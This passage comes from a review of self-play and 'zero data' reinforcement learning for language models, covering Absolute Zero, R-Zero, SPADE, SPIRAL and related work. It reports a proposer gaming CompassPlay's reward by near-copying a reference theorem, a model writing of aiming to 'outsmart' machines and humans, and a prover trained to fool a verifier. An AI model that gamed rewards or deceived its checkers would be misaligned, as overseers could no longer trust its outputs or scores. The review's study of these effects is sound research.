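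Reinforcement learning without self-play can produce this kind of transfer too. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports that training on mathematics prompts with reinforcement learning raised HumanEval scores by 24.4 points, although those prompts contained almost no programming. Training on chat prompts, with no reference answers, raised them by 23.8 points. If the subject of the tasks matters so little, Absolute Zero's gains in mathematics are weaker evidence of the quality of the tasks it invents.

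The gains also grew with the size of the model, which Zhao and colleagues took as a sign that scaling up would pay.

| Base model | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder 3B | 35.0 | 40.7 | 5.7 |
| Coder 7B | 40.2 | 50.4 | 10.2 |
| Coder 14B | 40.1 | 53.3 | 13.2 |
| Plain 7B | 39.8 | 46.8 | 7.0 |
| Plain 14B | 42.1 | 50.1 | 8.0 |

The trend is much weaker for the plain models, where doubling the size added only one point to the gain. The 14B coder model also started oddly low. Before training, it scored 20.2 in mathematics, below the 7B coder's 23.9, and solved no AIME competition problems. Part of its large gain was probably recovery from this poor start. Its final score is 2.9 points above the 7B coder's.

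### How much does the trained proposer contribute?

If the method works because of self-play, performance should drop sharply when the proposer isn't trained. Zhao and colleagues tested this on the plain 7B model by training only the solver. They also tried leaving out some task types and not showing the proposer any earlier tasks.

| Version | Overall score | Gain over base model |
|---|---|---|
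| Full method | 46.8 | 7.0 |
| Proposer not trained | 45.4 | 5.6 |
| No earlier tasks shown to the proposer | 43.8 | 4.0 |
| No induction tasks | 43.8 | 4.0 |
| Deduction tasks only | 43.3 | 3.5 |

The model kept four fifths of its gain when it received no reward for proposing good tasks. The table gives one score per version and no margin of error, and the 1.4 points it lost are equivalent to five AIME problems. Training the proposer may have made no real difference. Zhao and colleagues write that it "may not be the most critical factor for now".

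This doesn't mean that a fixed set of tasks would have done as well. Even without its own training, the proposer changed as the solver trained, because the two roles share a network. As the solver got better at reading and writing programs, the proposer may have got better at inventing them. The instructions also asked for difficult tasks at every step, whatever the reward. The ablations don't test whether adaptation matters, which would require freezing the proposer at its starting weights or training the solver on tasks written in advance.

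The results show that choices made by people mattered more than the proposer's reward. Training only on deduction, one of the three task types the researchers chose, halved the gain. Several attempts to improve the curriculum, including extra rewards for complex or varied programs, made no significant difference. When Zhao and colleagues asked the model to build programs from earlier ones so that difficulty would increase over time, the new programs often just returned the earlier program's result unchanged.

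### What "zero data" means

"Zero data" refers to the reinforcement learning stage, in which the model trains on no outside questions or answers. The base model had already learned from an enormous amount of human text and code. Without that, it could hardly have written a valid Python program, and the loop would never have started. AlphaZero, by contrast, started with random moves. Absolute Zero is therefore a way to get more out of a pretrained model, but it does not reduce the demand for pretraining text.

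People also supplied the verifier, the task types and the instructions. In the proposer's prompt, they asked for a program that requires "deep algorithmic reasoning", described the result as an I.Q. test for whoever has to solve it, and suggested using trees, graphs, recursion and dynamic programming. These instructions may explain what Zhao and colleagues call the "uh-oh moment", when the Llama model, while designing a task, wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". This reads like an exaggerated version of the request for a hard puzzle, but the researchers took it as a reason to keep such systems under human oversight.

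The claim does hold for the part of the process it describes. Zhao and colleagues say the single hand-written program was optional, since the base model could start the loop without it. Human tasks also gave the loop no lasting advantage, at least in one experiment. When the researchers filled the initial store with human-written problems from the programming site LeetCode, the model scored higher on code at first but levelled off at about the same point, and it did worse in mathematics.

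### Qwen improves even under random rewards

A month after Absolute Zero appeared, *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) made its scores harder to interpret. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the mathematics version of the same family, on ordinary problems but decided each reward by a coin flip. The model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 when they rewarded correct answers and 24.1 when they rewarded only wrong ones. On Llama and OLMo models, random rewards and rewards for wrong answers mostly had no effect or lowered scores.

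Shao and colleagues attribute much of the effect to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's habit of writing Python code as part of its reasoning. Before the training, the model did this in 65% of its answers, without being able to run the code, and those answers were right far more often than the rest. The share rose above 90% during training with random rewards. They attribute the rise to the training algorithm, GRPO, which compares several answers to the same question and strengthens those that score above average. GRPO also uses clipping, which limits how far one update can change the probability of a token. When rewards are random, clipping tends to strengthen whatever the model already does often.

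Other researchers dispute the explanation. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) points to contamination, the leaking of test problems into Qwen's pretraining data. It adds that the official prompt format lowers the base model's score, so some of the later gain only reverses that drop. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's outputs are.

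The most recent experiments suggest that contamination isn't the full explanation. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, used newly generated arithmetic problems, which can't have leaked, and tested versions of OLMo-2 from different points in its training. Random rewards did little for versions from the main pretraining stage, but some runs improved greatly when they started from versions saved soon after the developers switched to a smaller, curated mix of data. In one test, the researchers replaced the questions with random tokens and kept only the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run got above 23%. Average gains could be much smaller than those of the best runs, but the results show that a model can improve at mathematics without learning anything from the questions.

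A higher score on a Qwen model is therefore weak evidence that Absolute Zero's self-written tasks taught it something new. Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B, the plain model that Zhao and colleagues used, wrote code in 92.2% of its MATH-500 answers. It was right in 39.9% of those, against 61.5% when it reasoned in words. When training worked, 94% of the improvement came from problems on which the model stopped writing code. Shao and colleagues measured the untrained model at 41.6 on MATH-500, while Zhao and colleagues measured it at 64.8. Different testing conditions apparently caused this gap of more than twenty points, which is about twice Absolute Zero's average gain in mathematics on that model.

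Absolute Zero's rewards are not random, and correct rewards still did best in Shao and colleagues' experiments. *Where and What to Reward?* found that its gains on mathematics came mainly from fewer reasoning errors and hardly at all from better formatting. But Zhao and colleagues did not test their loop with random rewards, which would have shown how much of the gain depends on solving the tasks. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu suggest a control for papers of this kind that needs even less compute, which is to check that reinforcement learning at least beats the base model prompted with a few worked examples. The main results for Absolute Zero do not include this comparison.

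The Llama result is more informative, because random rewards seldom help Llama. Llama gained only 3.2 points, and nearly half of that came from one programming benchmark on which the base model had scored zero, quite possibly because its answers were in the wrong format.

Chae and colleagues let the models try each problem many times and counted it as solved if any attempt was right. With few attempts, the Absolute Zero models did better than the coder models they were trained from. With many attempts, the coder models caught up and moved slightly ahead, though the difference was not statistically significant. The training seems to have made good solutions more frequent without adding many that the coder models could never have found. Chae and colleagues tested only the 3B and 7B versions, so a larger model or a much longer training run might behave differently.

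## Later self-play systems and why some stall or collapse

Absolute Zero uses Python to check answers, so it only works for tasks that a program can verify. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) removed that requirement by using a vote among the model's own answers instead. Its models improved for a few rounds and then got worse. Much of the later work tries to explain or prevent this kind of decline.

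### R-Zero: a vote instead of a verifier

R-Zero trains two copies of the same base model separately. The challenger, which plays the part of the proposer, writes mathematics problems. The solver answers each one ten times, and its most common answer counts as correct. If a share p of the answers agrees with it, the challenger earns

1 − 2 × |p − ½|

minus a penalty for problems that resemble others in the batch. The reward is highest when half the answers agree. In each round, the trained challenger writes 8,000 problems, and the solver trains on those where between three and seven of the ten answers agree. It earns 1 for matching the majority answer and 0 otherwise.

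After three rounds, Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on seven mathematics tests had risen from 42.6 to 49.9, and Qwen3-8B-Base's from 48.6 to 53.7. With an untrained challenger, the 4B model improved by a third as much and the 8B model by two thirds as much, so training the challenger again made only a modest difference for the 8B model.

All three model sizes that Huang and colleagues tested eventually declined, though the larger models declined later. The 0.6B model peaked after the first round, while the 4B model's average dropped by about 2.6 points in the fourth.

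Labels became less accurate as training went on, but Huang and colleagues doubt that this is the main cause of the decline. Checked with Gemini, 71% of the 4B model's majority answers were correct in the first round and 42% in the fourth. The reward makes wrong labels likely because the challenger earns it for problems on which the solver's answers disagree, where a majority vote is least reliable. Yet the 0.6B model began to decline when 71% of its labels were correct, while the 4B model was still improving at 49%. Huang and colleagues suspect that training only on self-generated data also makes a model less varied and amplifies its biases.

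In *J-Zero*, Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) re-ran R-Zero and found that it peaked even earlier, after two rounds. They added a judge model that scores the answers and trains alongside the other two models. The 4B model then kept improving for all ten rounds they ran, whereas the gains levelled off after about three rounds when the judge was kept fixed.

The judge learns from pairs of answers in which one should be better because of how the models produced it. For example, an answer assembled from solved subtasks should be better than one written in a single attempt. Claude Opus 4.8 agreed with that ordering in only 21% of first-round cases, but in 70 to 80% of later ones, once the solver could handle the subtasks. J-Zero calls this "zero data", but the judge started as an off-the-shelf reward model, which already contained outside information about which answers are good.

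*G-Zero* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses no judge. A proposer model writes a question and a hint, and the other model learns to prefer the answer it gives with the hint. In Chu and colleagues' tests, G-Zero also peaked after two rounds.

### Bad tasks or bad rewards?

Most attempts to stop collapse have changed the reward. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested whether the choice of tasks admitted to training matters more than the reward. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base to predict the output of Python programs it had written. Their filter, like Absolute Zero's, admitted only programs that ran and gave the same output twice.

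Pu and colleagues combined this filter with different rewards. The solver earned points either for the correct output or for agreeing with its other answers. Under the agreement reward, if 12 of 16 attempts give the same wrong answer, each of the 12 earns 0.75. The proposer earned more for harder tasks, with difficulty measured against either the real output or the output the proposer had claimed. They repeated the experiment in a small artificial language in which every valid program has exactly one output.

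| Filter | Proposer's reward uses | Solver's reward uses | Accuracy, Python | Accuracy, small language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| On | Real output | Real output | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | Real output | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | Claimed output | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | Real output | Real output | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | Claimed output | Real output | 0.006 | 0.58 |
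| Off | Real output | Agreement | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Off | Claimed output | Agreement | 0.007 | 0.18 |

Every reward worked with the filter, including agreement, which doesn't depend on knowing the right answer. Every Python run without the filter collapsed, even when correct outputs were rewarded, because the training set filled up with programs that have no stable right answer, since their output changes from run to run. Such programs can't exist in the small language, where solvers rewarded for correct outputs stayed near their starting level without the filter. The claim that no reward is enough without a filter therefore holds for Python but not for every setting.

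Pu and colleagues also describe a "Grounded Proposer Paradox". When the solver was rewarded for agreement and the filter was off, the Python run collapsed sooner with a proposer scored against real outputs than with one scored against its own claims, even though one would expect scoring against real outputs to be safer. Their explanation is that the grounded proposer wrote cleaner programs, on which the solver's answers agreed more easily, so the solver could reach full agreement on wrong answers faster. With the filter on, the same proposer and solver reached 0.67.

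The evidence for the paradox is thin. It rests on how quickly two runs failed, and in the small language, the run with the better-informed proposer ended with the higher score (0.38 versus 0.18).

Accuracy was still 0.65 when the filter let through 20% of the failed programs, but it fell to 0.004 at 40%. The training data showed signs of trouble when only 5% got through, as the gap between the solver's agreement and its real accuracy rose from 0.16 to 0.44.

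The strict filter prevented collapse, but the model still stalled. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the proposer's outputs qualified for the training set. The solver kept learning from stored tasks for a while and then stopped improving.

### Where new information can come from

*Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, a 2026 position paper by Wei Liu, Siya Qi and colleagues, argues that having a model write more tasks for itself helps only if those tasks contain information that is new to the model and that it can learn.

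*CompassPlay* (2026) observes that two tasks with the same success rate can have very different training value, so difficulty is a poor measure of it. The system instead rewards the proposer when a training step on the new task would push the solver in the same direction as a step on a set of reference problems. With 32 mathematics problems as the reference, this reward beat Absolute Zero's difficulty reward by 1.5 points on code and 2.7 on mathematics, averaged over three runs. One further run trained only the solver and scored 48.0 in mathematics, against 47.7 for the difficulty reward. This supports the earlier finding that Absolute Zero gains little from training its proposer.

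The proposer can exploit the new reward too. In theorem proving, *CompassPlay* took the reference from a theorem that the proposer could see, and by iteration 75, 96% of the eligible new theorems were near-copies of that theorem. Training on a copy pushes the solver in almost exactly the right direction but teaches it nothing new. An extra reward for novelty reduced the copying.

*SPICE* (2025) gets new information from documents. One model plays both the challenger, which reads a passage and writes a question whose answer is in the text, and the reasoner, which has to answer without seeing the passage. The correct answer comes from the document, so the system doesn't need Python or a vote to determine it. As in R-Zero, the challenger gets the highest reward when about half of the reasoner's attempts succeed.

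*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) collects results for several methods on the same two base models. It also tests R-Few, the paper's version of R-Zero, which adds about 2,300 or 11,600 human-made examples (1% or 5% of a set of 232,000). General-Reasoner, in the last row, trained on the full set.

| Training | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
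|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| Absolute Zero | 46.9 | 52.8 |
| R-Zero | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| SPICE | 51.4 | 55.4 |
| R-Few, 1% of the human examples | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few, 5% of the human examples | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| General-Reasoner | 54.3 | 56.0 |

These are averages over nine tests of mathematics and general reasoning. Both methods that bring in outside material beat the two that don't. On the smaller model, training on all the human examples was still clearly best. On the larger model, using a twentieth of the examples worked as well as training on all of them.

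Small differences in the table mean little, because these scores depend heavily on how researchers run the tests. On GSM8K, a school mathematics test, Yu and colleagues report a score of 72.6 for the untrained 4B model, while the R-Zero paper reports 87.8. R-Zero's gain on that test is therefore 18 points by Yu and colleagues' figures and 4 points by the R-Zero paper's.

*SPICE* calls its document collection "near-inexhaustible". That may be true of the questions one could ask about the documents, but the documents are human text from the same finite stock that pretraining uses. SPICE gets more learning out of each document, but as an answer to the data wall, it still depends on text that people wrote.

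### SPADE: building whole environments

*SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) also draws on documents, but its model writes small interactive environments instead of single questions. In one role, the model designs an environment as a Python program with rules, a state that changes as the player acts, and a reward. It also writes a hint that mustn't reveal the answer. In the other role, it acts in that environment over several turns.

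The hint helps to measure whether an environment is worth training on. If the agent averages 0.30 without the hint and 0.65 with it, the designer's score is the difference, 0.35. The score is near zero if the agent has already mastered the environment or if the environment is impossible, because the hint doesn't help in either case. This score makes up 40% of the designer's reward, and the other 60% depends on whether the agent wins about half the time.

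Liu and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models, the largest with 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active for each token. They compared SPADE with training on RLVE, a fixed set of 400 human-engineered environments.

| Model | Before | Fixed environments (RLVE) | SPADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 38.9 | 42.5 | 44.1 |
| 8B | 49.8 | 53.8 | 55.5 |
| 30B | 50.2 | 53.0 | 58.3 |

About four fifths of the 30B model's gain came from higher scores on four sets of procedurally generated puzzles, which are fairly similar to the games it trained on. Its scores on AIME, a mathematics competition, rose by only about a point. In separate runs with simulated software tools, the 30B model gained 3.6 to 13.9 points on three tests of tool use.

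The ablations show that the loop depends heavily on its inputs. Without documents, the 30B model's average fell to 53.5, and at one point the designer produced the same rotating-maze game 41 times in a row. Without a memory of earlier environments, the average was 53.2. When the researchers removed both the memory and the designer's training, the average was 40.5, nearly ten points below the untrained model. This is the best evidence so far that training the proposer matters, although the experiment can't separate the effect of that training from the effect of the memory. With a fixed set of environments written by GPT-5.5, a stronger model, the average was 53.0.

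SPADE's advantage lasted through 400 training steps, while the partial versions peaked early. But the designer can't write an environment more complex than its model can express, which Liu and colleagues list as a limitation.

### SPIRAL and Sutskever's objection

Of these systems, *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to AlphaZero's form of self-play, in which players try to beat each other. One model plays both sides of three text games: noughts and crosses, Kuhn poker (played with a three-card deck) and a simple negotiation game. The winner earns 1 and the loser −1, and no person or judge model has to score anything.

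Training one network to play both sides of a game, where one side's win is the other's loss, is unstable. SPIRAL therefore compares each result with the average for that game and side, so a player gets no credit for advantages such as moving first. Without this correction, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none.

The researchers then gave the models eight tests of mathematics and general reasoning, with no further training. They also compared SPIRAL with fine-tuning on 25,000 games played by a stronger model.

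| Model | Before | Imitating 25,000 games | SPIRAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| OctoThinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Game skill did carry over, and imitation alone usually produced smaller gains. But the large gains were all on base models. The Llama model, already trained to follow instructions, gained 2.0 points, and the DeepSeek model, already trained to reason, gained 1.4. Training on Kuhn poker alone raised the 4B model to 43.4, nearly as high as training on all three games together. The game probably taught the base model to use abilities it already had, such as working through cases one by one, since a three-card game seems unlikely to contain enough new mathematics to explain a ten-point gain.

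Liu and colleagues argue that an improving opponent is essential. Models trained against a fixed Gemini model went from winning none of their games to winning 62.5%, and their reasoning scores levelled off. In self-play, the model won 51 to 52% of its games against itself from 16 steps earlier. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign of continued learning, but a model that had stopped improving would also win about half its games against its recent self. Noughts and crosses always ends in a draw between perfect players, so self-play on that game can't keep getting harder for long.

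In his November 2025 interview with Patel, Sutskever called the older, competitive form of self-play "too narrow", saying it develops only skills such as negotiation, conflict, strategy and some social abilities. SPIRAL is some evidence against this, since its games improved mathematics scores, but its small gains on already trained models fit his view.

He thought the idea "did find a home" in debate, in prover-verifier training and in setups where a model acts as judge and has an incentive to find mistakes. He called these related adversarial methods rather than exactly self-play. He also thought competition could make models less alike. He said models from different companies resemble one another because they pretrain on the same data, whereas an agent that sees its rivals taking one approach has a reason to try another.

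*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), by Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI, describes a game between two models that was meant to make solutions easier to check. A large model, the prover, solves school mathematics problems, and a small verifier learns to predict whether each solution is correct. In some rounds the prover is rewarded for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in others for wrong solutions that the verifier accepts. Over training, the verifier became harder to fool, and people working under time pressure became better at judging the solutions the prover wrote when rewarded for being correct. The problems and answers still came from a human-made dataset.

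David Silver, who led the AlphaZero work, and the reinforcement learning pioneer Richard Sutton gave a broader answer to the narrowness problem in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They accept that agents trained in simulated games did not cope with open-ended problems outside them. They propose that agents learn from long-running interaction with the real world, with rewards based on measurable results such as exam marks or a user's heart rate. This would supply new information without new human text, but learning would be much slower than in a board game because agents would have to wait for real-world results.

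### What ordinary reinforcement learning adds

The best-known reasoning models did not need self-play. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the experimental forerunner of R1, with RLVR on mathematics, programming and similar tasks that already had answers or tests. The model learned from its own attempts, but it had no opponent and did not choose its tasks. Its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

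Researchers disagree about whether such training adds abilities or makes existing ones more reliable. In 2025 Yue and colleagues gave models many attempts at each problem. RLVR models did better than their base models with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with enough attempts. Chae and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they tested Absolute Zero this way. A base model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 72% chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts. These results suggest that RLVR mostly makes models more reliable on problems they could already solve occasionally.

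Wen and colleagues replied in 2025 by arguing that many of the base models' successes after repeated attempts are lucky guesses. When they counted only answers with sound reasoning, the RLVR models stayed ahead. In the other main reply, Nvidia's *ProRL* (2025) trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of tasks, and it learned to solve some puzzles that its base model never solved, however many attempts it was given. The two sides are probably describing different amounts of training. Short runs on familiar mathematics seem mainly to make a model more reliable at what it can already do, while long runs on unfamiliar tasks can add new abilities. Most of the self-play experiments described here are closer to the short runs.

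It is unclear how much the leading laboratories use self-play. Sutskever told Patel that, from what he hears, all the companies have teams building new environments for reinforcement learning, and the SPADE paper cites press reports of budgets above $1 billion a year. In both accounts developers commission the tasks, which is RLVR on a larger scale. Company researchers do publish self-play work, such as Tencent's R-Zero, but the experiments described here used open models of at most 30 billion parameters, so they don't show that self-play contributed to the results of the strongest commercial models.
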